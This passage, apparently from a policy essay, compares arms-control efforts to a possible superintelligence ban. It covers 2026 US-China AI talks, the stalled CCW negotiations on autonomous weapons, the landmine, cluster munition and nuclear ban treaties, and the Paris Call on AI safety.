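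Governments could count large data centers, which are as visible as Soviet radars were. But a radar's capacity was fairly stable, while negotiators would have to keep lowering any limit on computing as algorithms improved. The ABM Treaty also let each side keep a small missile defense, which satisfied its generals and did little harm. Advocates of a superintelligence ban cannot make a similar concession, such as allowing each country one supervised site, because they fear even a single superintelligent system.

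### Signals from Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. Both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using it. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

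On November 10 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China would compete but also work together to reduce risks. The dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Days later the United States moved to stop data centers in several other countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

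The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders the same day that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) instead reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, which would be a narrower objection but would still cover a treaty. Both report that he also rejected anything meant to control or stifle the technology.

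Bessent then said that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also argued that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

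These steps are more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, than the ABM Treaty. They may prevent a misunderstanding, but they do not limit what either country builds. The superpowers signed the treaty nine years after they set up the hotline. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs among the main unresolved issues.

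## Decision by consensus: the long effort to ban autonomous weapons

The ABM Treaty needed the agreement of only two governments, but a ban on autonomous weapons under the CCW needs the agreement of all 128 parties to the convention, because they decide by consensus and any one of them can block a decision. The parties agreed in 2013 to start discussing these weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years working on an "instrument", without settling whether it will be legally binding.

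The effort to ban autonomous weapons is the closest case to a ban on superintelligence because it also concerns AI, began before armies used the technology widely, and involves some of the same people. The Future of Life Institute, which published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, was also the main group behind "Slaughterbots", a widely watched video about killer drones. Stuart Russell advised on the video.

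### Thirteen years of talks

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) traces opposition to autonomous weapons back to scholars who worried about military AI in the early 2000s, some of whom formed a committee for robot arms control in 2009. Governments paid attention only after Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012 and helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, brought the subject to the Human Rights Council that summer, and in November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold talks.

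Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a formal group of governmental experts has met since 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding, and endorsing them does not stop a government from building such weapons. Rosert and Sauer note that the group's mandate let it discuss the issue but not prepare negotiations. Campaigners criticized this approach as slow and unambitious.

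The parties strengthened the mandate slightly in 2023 by asking the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair then produced a draft and kept revising it. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

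Supporters also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its disarmament committee approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Later resolutions passed by 161 to 3 in 2024, with 13 abstentions, and by 156 to 5 in 2025, with 8 abstentions. Russia voted against all three, while the United States voted for the first two and against the third. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. None of these resolutions is binding.

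In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes this as a deadline for starting negotiations, a less demanding target that governments have arguably missed too.

### Why autonomy is harder to ban than a laser or a mine

Rosert and Sauer predicted in 2020 that the campaign would probably fail to get a binding treaty from the CCW. They argued that it had copied the successful campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, although autonomous weapons differ from both in important ways.

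| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a ban must identify | A laser designed to blind | A type of mine | A function that almost any weapon could have |
| Typical injury | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | None of its own |
| Main legal objection | Unnecessary suffering | Kills civilians and soldiers alike | Disputed |
| Leading governments | Sweden and France | Canada | None by 2020 |

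The first row describes the main problem. Autonomy is something a weapon does at certain moments. An army can add it to an existing drone, switch it on for part of a flight, or use it to find targets but not to fire. From the outside, an autonomous drone may look exactly like one flown by a pilot. Campaigners therefore cannot easily draw the clear line between bad and acceptable weapons that a stigma requires.

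Campaigners rely on pictures and medical evidence, but autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury. An autonomous drone kills with the same explosives as a piloted one, so a surgeon could not tell their victims apart. There is also no iconic photograph of people killed by an autonomous drone. The name "killer robots" attracts attention, but it also makes the subject sound like science fiction, which lets opponents call the talks premature.

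The legal objection is also less certain. Critics say machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers or judge whether an attack is worth the harm to bystanders. Supporters reply that better sensors may eventually make machines more accurate than frightened soldiers. Even some opponents concede that armies could use such weapons lawfully in a few settings. The weapons do clearly violate the principle that people should keep meaningful control over force, but that principle is not yet a binding rule.

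By 2020, defining autonomy had become less of a problem, and both sides could at least agree on what function they were arguing about. The Pentagon had defined autonomy in 2012 as selecting and attacking targets without human intervention, and the Red Cross and the campaign later adopted much the same definition.

### Three recommendations

Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to change their argument, their demand and the way the CCW makes decisions.

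1. **Argue from dignity.** Better technology could make machines more accurate and so defeat the claim that they kill indiscriminately. It would not answer the objection that letting a machine decide to kill someone treats that person as an object.
2. **Require human control.** A treaty could oblige armies to keep meaningful human control over every weapon, so negotiators would not have to define a forbidden class.
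3. **Challenge consensus.** Unanimity is a custom in Geneva, and the convention does not necessarily require it. The parties could in theory vote.

The campaign has largely followed the second piece of advice and partly followed the first. It had already included a positive obligation in a 2019 paper on a future treaty. On its website, the coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, describes its policy as a call for law "to ensure human control over force" and lists "digital dehumanisation" among its concerns. It still has a petition for a treaty banning killer robots, listed in the menu of its page *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The petition is compatible with the policy, since a petition needs a short demand.

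Other supporters want a mix of prohibitions and regulation. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. He would regulate autonomous weapons more generally. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a similar approach since 2021, and its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) again asked states to preserve meaningful human control.

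The lawyer Natalie Nunn draws on the CCW's history to defend this approach in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026). The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons covers those "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and governments have argued for years about munitions that burn people but have another main purpose. Nunn would therefore base the rules on what a system may do and where, regardless of what its makers call it. She would also require logs so that investigators could reconstruct an attack. Logs are useful because an autonomous strike leaves little other evidence.

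The demand for human control also has a weakness. Rosert and Sauer observed that most governments already paid lip service to it, and a rule that everyone claims to follow is easy to agree on but hard to enforce. Negotiators would still have to decide how much control is enough.

### How war overtook the word "preemptive"

A ban on autonomous weapons would never have been entirely preemptive, because some already existed. The Israeli Harpy, a drone dating from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it, without a person choosing the target. Campaigners mainly hoped to prevent autonomous weapons that would target people, and evidence of those has accumulated slowly.

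- **Libya, 2020.** A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that government-aligned forces had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating troops. The panel described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that they had chosen their own targets on that occasion or that they had killed anyone.
- **Ukraine, 2023.** The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had attacked Russian targets without human oversight, though only on a small scale.
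- **Ukraine, 2025.** Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was using a drone called the V2U, which used AI to search for and select targets by itself.

This evidence comes from a manufacturer, a government at war and a panel that relied partly on wreckage and informants. Better evidence may be impossible to get without an army's own records. In November 2026, activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared in "select instances" but were not yet widely used, ABC News reports.

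AI that recommends targets is already much more common. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Israel and the United States have used such systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. These systems fall outside the usual definition of autonomous weapons if a person approves each attack. But the article also mentions reports that the American military wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds per decision, while a hundred officers would have six minutes. The first is hardly human control, but a treaty that required only a person's approval for each strike would allow both.

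Brazil's delegate told the 2026 conference that autonomous weapons were "not weapons of the future" and that diplomats were late. Supporters of a treaty can still act while the weapons are rare, but they have lost the advantage of acting before anyone used them.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva on November 16 to decide whether to start negotiating. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) reports that 50 states, led by Ireland and including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had asked for a strict mandate. Under their plan, experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. Seven countries, including Ireland and Brazil, formally proposed a binding treaty within a year.

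Support grew during the week. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument at the midpoint, and news agencies reported about 100. The campaign's worldwide figure of 130, which Edwards cites, includes positions taken outside the conference. The campaign says only about a dozen states are opposed, among them Russia, the United States and Israel.

A dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the first day of talks, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure later forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and much of the bargaining moved to private meetings. Countries outside the convention could not take part, and on the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair in protest.

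*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and the account is based partly on what delegates said in corridors.

| Time | What the draft mandate offered |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same idea, but with every operative part in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed |
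| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The parties adopted the last version before dawn on November 21. They have two years to do the work, so a text should be ready by 2028. Turning it into a binding protocol would take another decision by consensus.

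The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than campaigners feared. In 2019, at Russia's own suggestion, the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. But that mandate specified a convention from the start. The word "protocol" was removed from the Geneva mandate before "negotiate" was, and its removal left no assurance that the result would be legally binding.

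Supporters of the outcome can point out that the previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose diplomat Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*).

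### Who blocked what

Most accounts blame Russia, but they disagree about the United States. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only Russia, while Løvold's headline names both countries. The Swiss news report that Ziegler quotes singles out the United States as an opponent of a specific mandate. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering, whereas American delegates were looking for a way to reach consensus. Thöni said only that "some countries" had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). A report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), mentions disagreements without naming any country.

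Most of these accounts are compatible, because a government can oppose binding rules without obstructing the talks. The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules, as Le Poidevin's *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) had reported before the conference opened. The United States preferred to let each state set its own controls under existing law, and proposed taking five years to agree on a mandate. Russia did most of the obstructing. It fought over procedure on the first day and, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), repeatedly took the floor on Friday with objections and small amendments. Its delegates reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized them to accept negotiations of any kind.

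By that reading, the majority gave up a binding treaty to win over both powers, then dropped the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" to win over Russia. If Russia had relented at two in the morning, the mandate would have been stronger but still would not have guaranteed a treaty.

The reports on Europe are harder to reconcile. Bot Mutiny, summarizing the Guardian's account, lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a nonbinding agreement. This is plausible for Britain, which had stayed out of the Irish-led group, but France and Germany had joined it a month earlier. They may have changed position during the week, or the Guardian may have read too much into their caution.

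### Why the talks stalled

Campaigners most often cite the consensus rule as the explanation. It clearly mattered in November, when roughly three-quarters of the parties wanted a binding instrument but did not get one. Nunn describes the rule as a ceiling on what the CCW can achieve. The convention has not restricted a weapon since 1996, when it tightened its rules on mines. Its last protocol, in 2003, deals with clearing unexploded munitions.

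But the parties adopted the ban on blinding lasers under the same consensus rule, once the Pentagon had decided it could do without such weapons. The rule lets a government block a treaty, but the government still needs a reason to object. Russia did not need the veto to stay free of new obligations, since a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. By blocking negotiations, it avoided the embarrassment of rejecting a finished treaty that most other countries had joined.

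Rosert and Sauer proposed majority voting, which would remove a single government's power to block a decision. But a government that benefits from consensus can object to giving it up. The new mandate includes the words "by consensus", which makes a change even less likely before 2028. Several campaigners now want to negotiate a separate treaty outside the CCW.

Military demand explains the objections. An autonomous drone can keep attacking after the enemy jams its radio link, needs fewer people, and can react faster than an operator. The war in Ukraine has made these advantages valuable, and the leading opponents are also large arms producers. But demand does not determine every government's position. Ukraine depends on drones as heavily as any country, yet the Guardian counted it among the states willing to accept a new protocol. A country can want a weapon for the current war and still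 want limits on it, particularly if its enemy has the weapon too.

The lack of a clear definition probably explains the slow start better than the recent failure. In the early years, delegates spent much of their time debating what autonomy meant. By 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from a draft, and on the last night delegates argued about whether to negotiate and whether to promise binding law. The dispute over the weapons' legal status did more damage than the unclear definition. On Thursday, delegates added language saying the new text would mostly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". That qualification reflects the opponents' view that current law is already enough.

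Rosert and Sauer blamed the campaign's strategy, and events since 2020 partly test their theory. They counted 30 supporting states, almost none of them Western, and thought a successful campaign needed about a third of all countries and a leading government. The campaign has since won the support of about 100 states, and Ireland leads a group that includes large European powers. The campaign has also moved toward the demand they recommended, but there is still no treaty. Strategy helped build the majority, but the opposition of a few well-armed states, each with a veto, seems to have mattered more.

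### Would superintelligence meet the same obstacles?

Superintelligence would be at least as hard to define as autonomous weapons because, like autonomy, it comes in degrees. Campaigners would also have no typical injury to show a conference, as was the case with autonomous weapons. Opponents could again call the subject science fiction and say that existing law is sufficient.

Campaigners could borrow the idea of a positive obligation. A treaty might forbid anyone to build an AI system that its operators cannot reliably control. If Browne, Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, this would prohibit superintelligence for now without having to define it, and the prohibition would lapse if someone solved the control problem. But companies would claim, much as armies do, that they already keep their systems under control, and someone would have to judge that claim before the system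 existed.

Military demand is so far a weaker obstacle to banning superintelligence than to banning autonomous weapons. No army can field a superintelligence, so none has planned a campaign around one or lost troops for lack of one, and a ban could still be fully preemptive. This advantage may not last, because forecasts alone can create demand, as they did for aircraft in 1907, and armies already use weaker AI.

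The consensus rule would apply only if campaigners took their case to a forum that uses it. They have good reason to avoid one, because the chief obstructor in Geneva was Russia, which is not among the leaders in advanced AI, and a superintelligence treaty could begin without it. The treaty could not begin without the United States and China, however, and voting rules hardly matter for those two. If the rest of the world outvoted them and adopted a treaty, their companies would still go on training models.

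Delay would be the greatest difficulty for people who fear superintelligence. The CCW's formal expert group first met in 2017, the year researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's leading AI models, and its work has not yet led to a treaty. Governments can still save lives by agreeing on rules for autonomous drones after armies have used them. But if advocates of a superintelligence ban are right about the danger, a ban agreed after superintelligence is in use would come too late.

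## Treaties made without the leading military powers

Governments that want a strict ban can negotiate one without the countries that oppose it. They can leave a forum that requires consensus, write a treaty among themselves under majority rules, and rely on stigma to discourage other countries from using or owning the weapon. Groups of states and campaigners have done this three times, for landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. The approach is called humanitarian disarmament because its supporters justify the bans by the harm the weapons do to people.

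These treaties are precedents for making a ban without the strongest powers, but not for making one preemptively, since all three kinds of weapon had been in service for decades.

### How governments made the Mine Ban Treaty

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or catches a tripwire, and it can stay dangerous for decades after soldiers leave. Six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. In May 1996, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened their rules on mines but refused to ban antipersonnel mines, so the campaign's allies sought a ban outside the convention.

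1. **National bans.** Belgium outlawed antipersonnel mines in March 1995, and other governments soon gave up using or exporting them. These countries had already paid the price of a ban before anyone negotiated one.
2. **An invitation.** In October 1996 Canada hosted fifty governments that said they wanted a ban. At the end of the meeting its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them with an invitation to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not exist yet.
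3. **A friendly draft.** Austria wrote the text, and governments discussed it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels in the first half of 1997. Rosert and Sauer also credit regional conferences, where officials could learn about the problem.
4. **An entry test.** In Brussels, 97 countries signed a declaration in favor of a total ban. Only countries that endorsed it could take full part in the final negotiation. The rest could watch.
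5. **A voting rule.** The negotiators met in Oslo for less than three weeks in September 1997. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide.
6. **Signature.** On December 3 and 4, 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, and Canada ratified it on the first day, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). It entered into force in March 1999, after the fortieth ratification.

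The United States joined the Oslo talks on banning anti-personnel mines late, and asked for an exemption for mines in Korea and a nine-year delay. The other delegations refused, and President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. Nobody had to call a vote, because the American delegates knew they would lose. In Vienna two years earlier, American and British objections had shaped the ban on blinding lasers because it could not be adopted without their agreement.

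The resulting treaty is strict. According to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's yearly survey, members must immediately stop using, producing, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, and those that can afford it must help survivors. The treaty allows no reservations. It has no inspectorate, so the campaign does much of the work of checking compliance through the survey.

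Britain, France, Germany and Italy all owned mines and were among the first to sign the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not join, but the treaty still got some well-equipped armies to give up their mines.

### What the later treaties changed

Norway used the same procedure for cluster munitions after the CCW's parties again failed to agree on a ban. These weapons scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. MAG, a charity that clears mines, says the mine treaty inspired the 2008 convention. Campaigners also linked the two weapons by calling cluster munitions "de facto landmines", as Rosert and Sauer note.

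Negotiators of the cluster munitions treaty made two concessions that the mine treaty does not contain. They exempted weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can detect a single target and disable itself, among other conditions. They also let members fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions, which was important to NATO countries because they expect to fight beside Americans. Britain, which had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, gave them up during the final talks in Dublin.

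The campaign for a nuclear treaty had a harder task. Rosert and Sauer write that it drew renewed attention to the scientific evidence about what nuclear explosions do to people and united academics, retired statesmen and non-nuclear governments. This time supporters could stay within the UN, because the General Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies boycotted the talks.

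| | Mines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final negotiation | Oslo, September 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 | New York, July 2017 |
| Ratifications needed | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Entry into force | 1999 | 2010 | 2021 |
| Parties | 166 in late 2025, before five left | More than 110 | 74 at the start of 2026 |
| Did current owners join? | Yes, many | Yes, including Britain, France and Germany | No |

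The last row shows the main difference. The original members of the first two treaties included states that had the weapons and destroyed them, but no original member of the third had any.

### Mines and cluster munitions outside the treaties

More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen still made them or reserved the right to. Open trade between governments had nearly stopped. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and some countries outside the treaty have also cut their stocks. Campaigners once estimated that China held 110 million mines, and in 2014 the Chinese government said it had fewer than five million. The earlier estimate may have been far too high, but China had clearly stopped trying to justify a huge stockpile.

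For a long time, even countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty avoided attacking it in public. The UN General Assembly votes every year on a resolution that urges all states to join, and until 2023 countries that disliked the treaty abstained. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2024) records that Russia became the first country to vote against the resolution that year, after laying mines across much of Ukraine.

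The United States shows both how far stigma can reach and how easily a government can shake it off.

| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Congress halts exports | Toward the ban |
| 1997–98 | Clinton refuses to sign, then aims to join by 2006 | Mixed |
| 2004 | George W. Bush drops that aim and keeps mines that self-destruct | Away |
| 2014 | Obama gives up production, and use outside Korea | Toward |
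| 2020 | Trump lets commanders use mines anywhere | Away |
| 2022 | Biden restores the 2014 limits | Toward |
| November 2024 | Biden sends mines to Ukraine | Away |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon cancels the 2022 limits | Away |

US use of antipersonnel mines changed less than US policy on them. Apart from a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002, US forces are not known to have used the mines since the Gulf War of 1991. The transfers to Ukraine were the first US exports of the mines in three decades, and Ukraine, as a treaty member, had promised never to acquire them. Survivors protested the decision at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia that month, and their picture is on the cover of the survey described in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025).

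Stigma also affected an American arms maker. Textron, the last US producer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, saying the political climate had made it hard to get foreign sales approved. The Army still had large stocks, however, and in 2023 the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine.

It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the treaties, because many officers already thought mines were of limited use. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the Gulf War coalition, told Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible. The treaty probably also made a moderately useful weapon embarrassing to use, which was enough to restrain most armies.

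Casualties are a poor measure of the treaty's success because they depend heavily on which wars are being fought. The campaign recorded roughly 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosives left over from war in 1999, and about 3,500 in 2013. In 2025 the number was at least 6,929, the highest since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which lists new use, production and acquisition of mines among the causes. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty.

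The governments that Landmine Monitor lists as recent users, Myanmar, Russia, Iran and North Korea, are all outside the treaty. They were still on the list a year later, according to UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). These governments care less about the disapproval of treaty members than about winning.

Clearance is the treaty's most tangible benefit, and it does not depend on countries outside it. According to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), teams cleared 163 square kilometers in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines. A ban on a technology that does not exist yet would have nothing to clear, so it could be justified only by what it prevented.

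### The nuclear treaty

On July 7, 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Singapore abstained, and the Netherlands, which attended under pressure from its parliament, cast the only vote against. The Netherlands hosts American nuclear bombs under NATO arrangements, and the treaty would have required it to remove them.

No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and no cut in any nuclear arsenal can be traced to it. Two months after the treaty entered into force, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, although it had earlier planned to reduce the stockpile to 180. China's arsenal grew from about 350 warheads to about 600 between 2021 and 2025. The United States and Russia still dismantle old warheads, but they retired most of those under earlier decisions.

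The treaty's defenders can say that it is young, and that it has given some banks and pension funds a reason to stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. It also gives non-nuclear states a legal text to cite. But the mine treaty had changed the behavior of countries that had not joined it within a few years. Governments that own nuclear weapons, and many of the allies they protect, think their survival may depend on those weapons. Disapproval from countries that never had them matters little to them by comparison.

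### The countries that left

Lithuania became the first country to leave any of the three treaties when its withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect in March 2025. Its parliament had voted to leave in July 2024. Lithuania had no cluster munitions at the time, but the government argued that Russia was using them in Ukraine and that Lithuania should not rule out any means of defense.

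The mine treaty suffered the larger setback. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing growing military threats from Russia, according to The Financial Express' *Landmine casualties hit 4 year high*. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on February 20, 2026. The treaty lost only 3 percent of the 166 members that Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counted before the exits, but all five countries border Russia and were the members most likely to need mines.

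Finland has gone furthest in replacing the mines it gave up. It joined the treaty only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. It now plans to buy a million new ones for €100 million, with contracts expected by late 2027 and production from 2028 (Zaghloul, 2026, *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*). *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) links the plan to Russia's military buildup near NATO's northern flank.

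*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a report by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, examines the Finnish reversal. It mentions Finnish and American politics and Finland's population and economy, but gives most weight to what the Finns learned from the war in Ukraine about Russian strategy and tactics. Finland and Sweden plan to fight together, and FOI expects trouble between them because Sweden has stayed in the treaty and interprets it strictly.

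Royse's rule about effective weapons explains the withdrawals better than a general collapse of respect for treaties. Finland gave up mines when it thought it could manage without them and took them back when it changed its mind, much as France and Germany had done with aerial bombing. The five governments also obeyed the treaty until they were legally free of it, which suggests they still cared about their reputations.

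Ukraine could not leave the same way, because the treaty does not let a country at war leave until the war is over. It instead announced that it had "suspended" the treaty. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Landmine Monitor also calls the move unlawful. At the end of 2026 the treaty still binds about 160 countries, but it no longer restrains most of the states on Russia's western border. Norway, which also borders Russia, said in 2025 that it would stay in the treaty.

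### Superintelligence without Washington and Beijing

This method appeals to opponents of superintelligence because it is fast. Fourteen months passed between Axworthy's invitation and the signing, while the CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years without agreeing on a treaty. A coalition could also refuse to weaken its text to satisfy governments that do not intend to comply.

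A superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would leave out the two countries where nearly all frontier models are built. It would resemble the nuclear ban treaty more than the mine ban treaty in this respect. The resemblance is incomplete because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and smaller developers work in France and Canada. If Britain banned superintelligence research, Google would have to stop that work there or move it, and it could probably move it.

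A superintelligence ban that only some countries joined would also be worth much less than a similar ban on landmines, because each country that stops laying mines prevents some injuries, whatever Russia does.

Advocates can reply that the rest of the world has leverage that the landmine campaign lacked. Almost any country can make a mine, and Finland expects to pay €100 for each one it orders. Advanced AI chips depend on a handful of companies, many of them in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and one of the best chipmaking machines from the Dutch supplier ASML costs more than Finland's order of a million mines. If those four governments agreed to supply only countries that accepted a ban, they could make it harder for the others to develop advanced AI.

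The Netherlands has already shown that withholding equipment can hurt, by refusing since 2019 to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. But the Dutch did so under American pressure. Using the same weapon against the United States would be a different matter:

- ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source made in California, so Washington could retaliate by cutting off ASML.
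- Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense, and Taiwan's diplomatic isolation would make it hard even to join a treaty.
- Data centers already hold millions of chips, which would keep working after deliveries stopped.

The Dutch vote against the nuclear treaty suggests that American allies may oppose a ban that conflicts with American protection. The supplier countries would probably be most useful in a treaty that both the United States and China wanted, where they could help inspectors count chips and stop supplying any member that cheated. If both powers opposed the treaty, the supplier countries could perhaps make superintelligence more expensive to build and delay it by a few years.

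A coalition could also restrict access to its markets. Aguirre wants every country to exclude AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements, and also calls for licensing, liability and a halt to AI systems that improve themselves. Textron's experience suggests that lost foreign sales can influence a company even if its own government has not joined a treaty. But Textron gave up a minor product, and an AI company that expected superintelligence to transform the economy might accept losing several foreign markets to build it first.

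### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Smaller countries have begun to act together on AI, but so far they have not tried to ban anything. In September 2026, 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. The *Call* asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Aguirre notes that the day after the leaders signed, President Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme for governing AI.

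Finland helped lead this effort while preparing to make landmines again, and Zaghloul questions how the two fit together. The leaders of Estonia and Latvia also signed the call. A government can consistently want one treaty and leave another, but these governments recently chose to leave the landmine ban when they came to think they needed the mines.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. It also adds "verification" to the areas that need immediate results.

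The signatories of the Paris Call promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, including for the risk that people lose control of them. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and to being able to shut down the models they control, even during training. They will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no limit on what anyone may build. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak. Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

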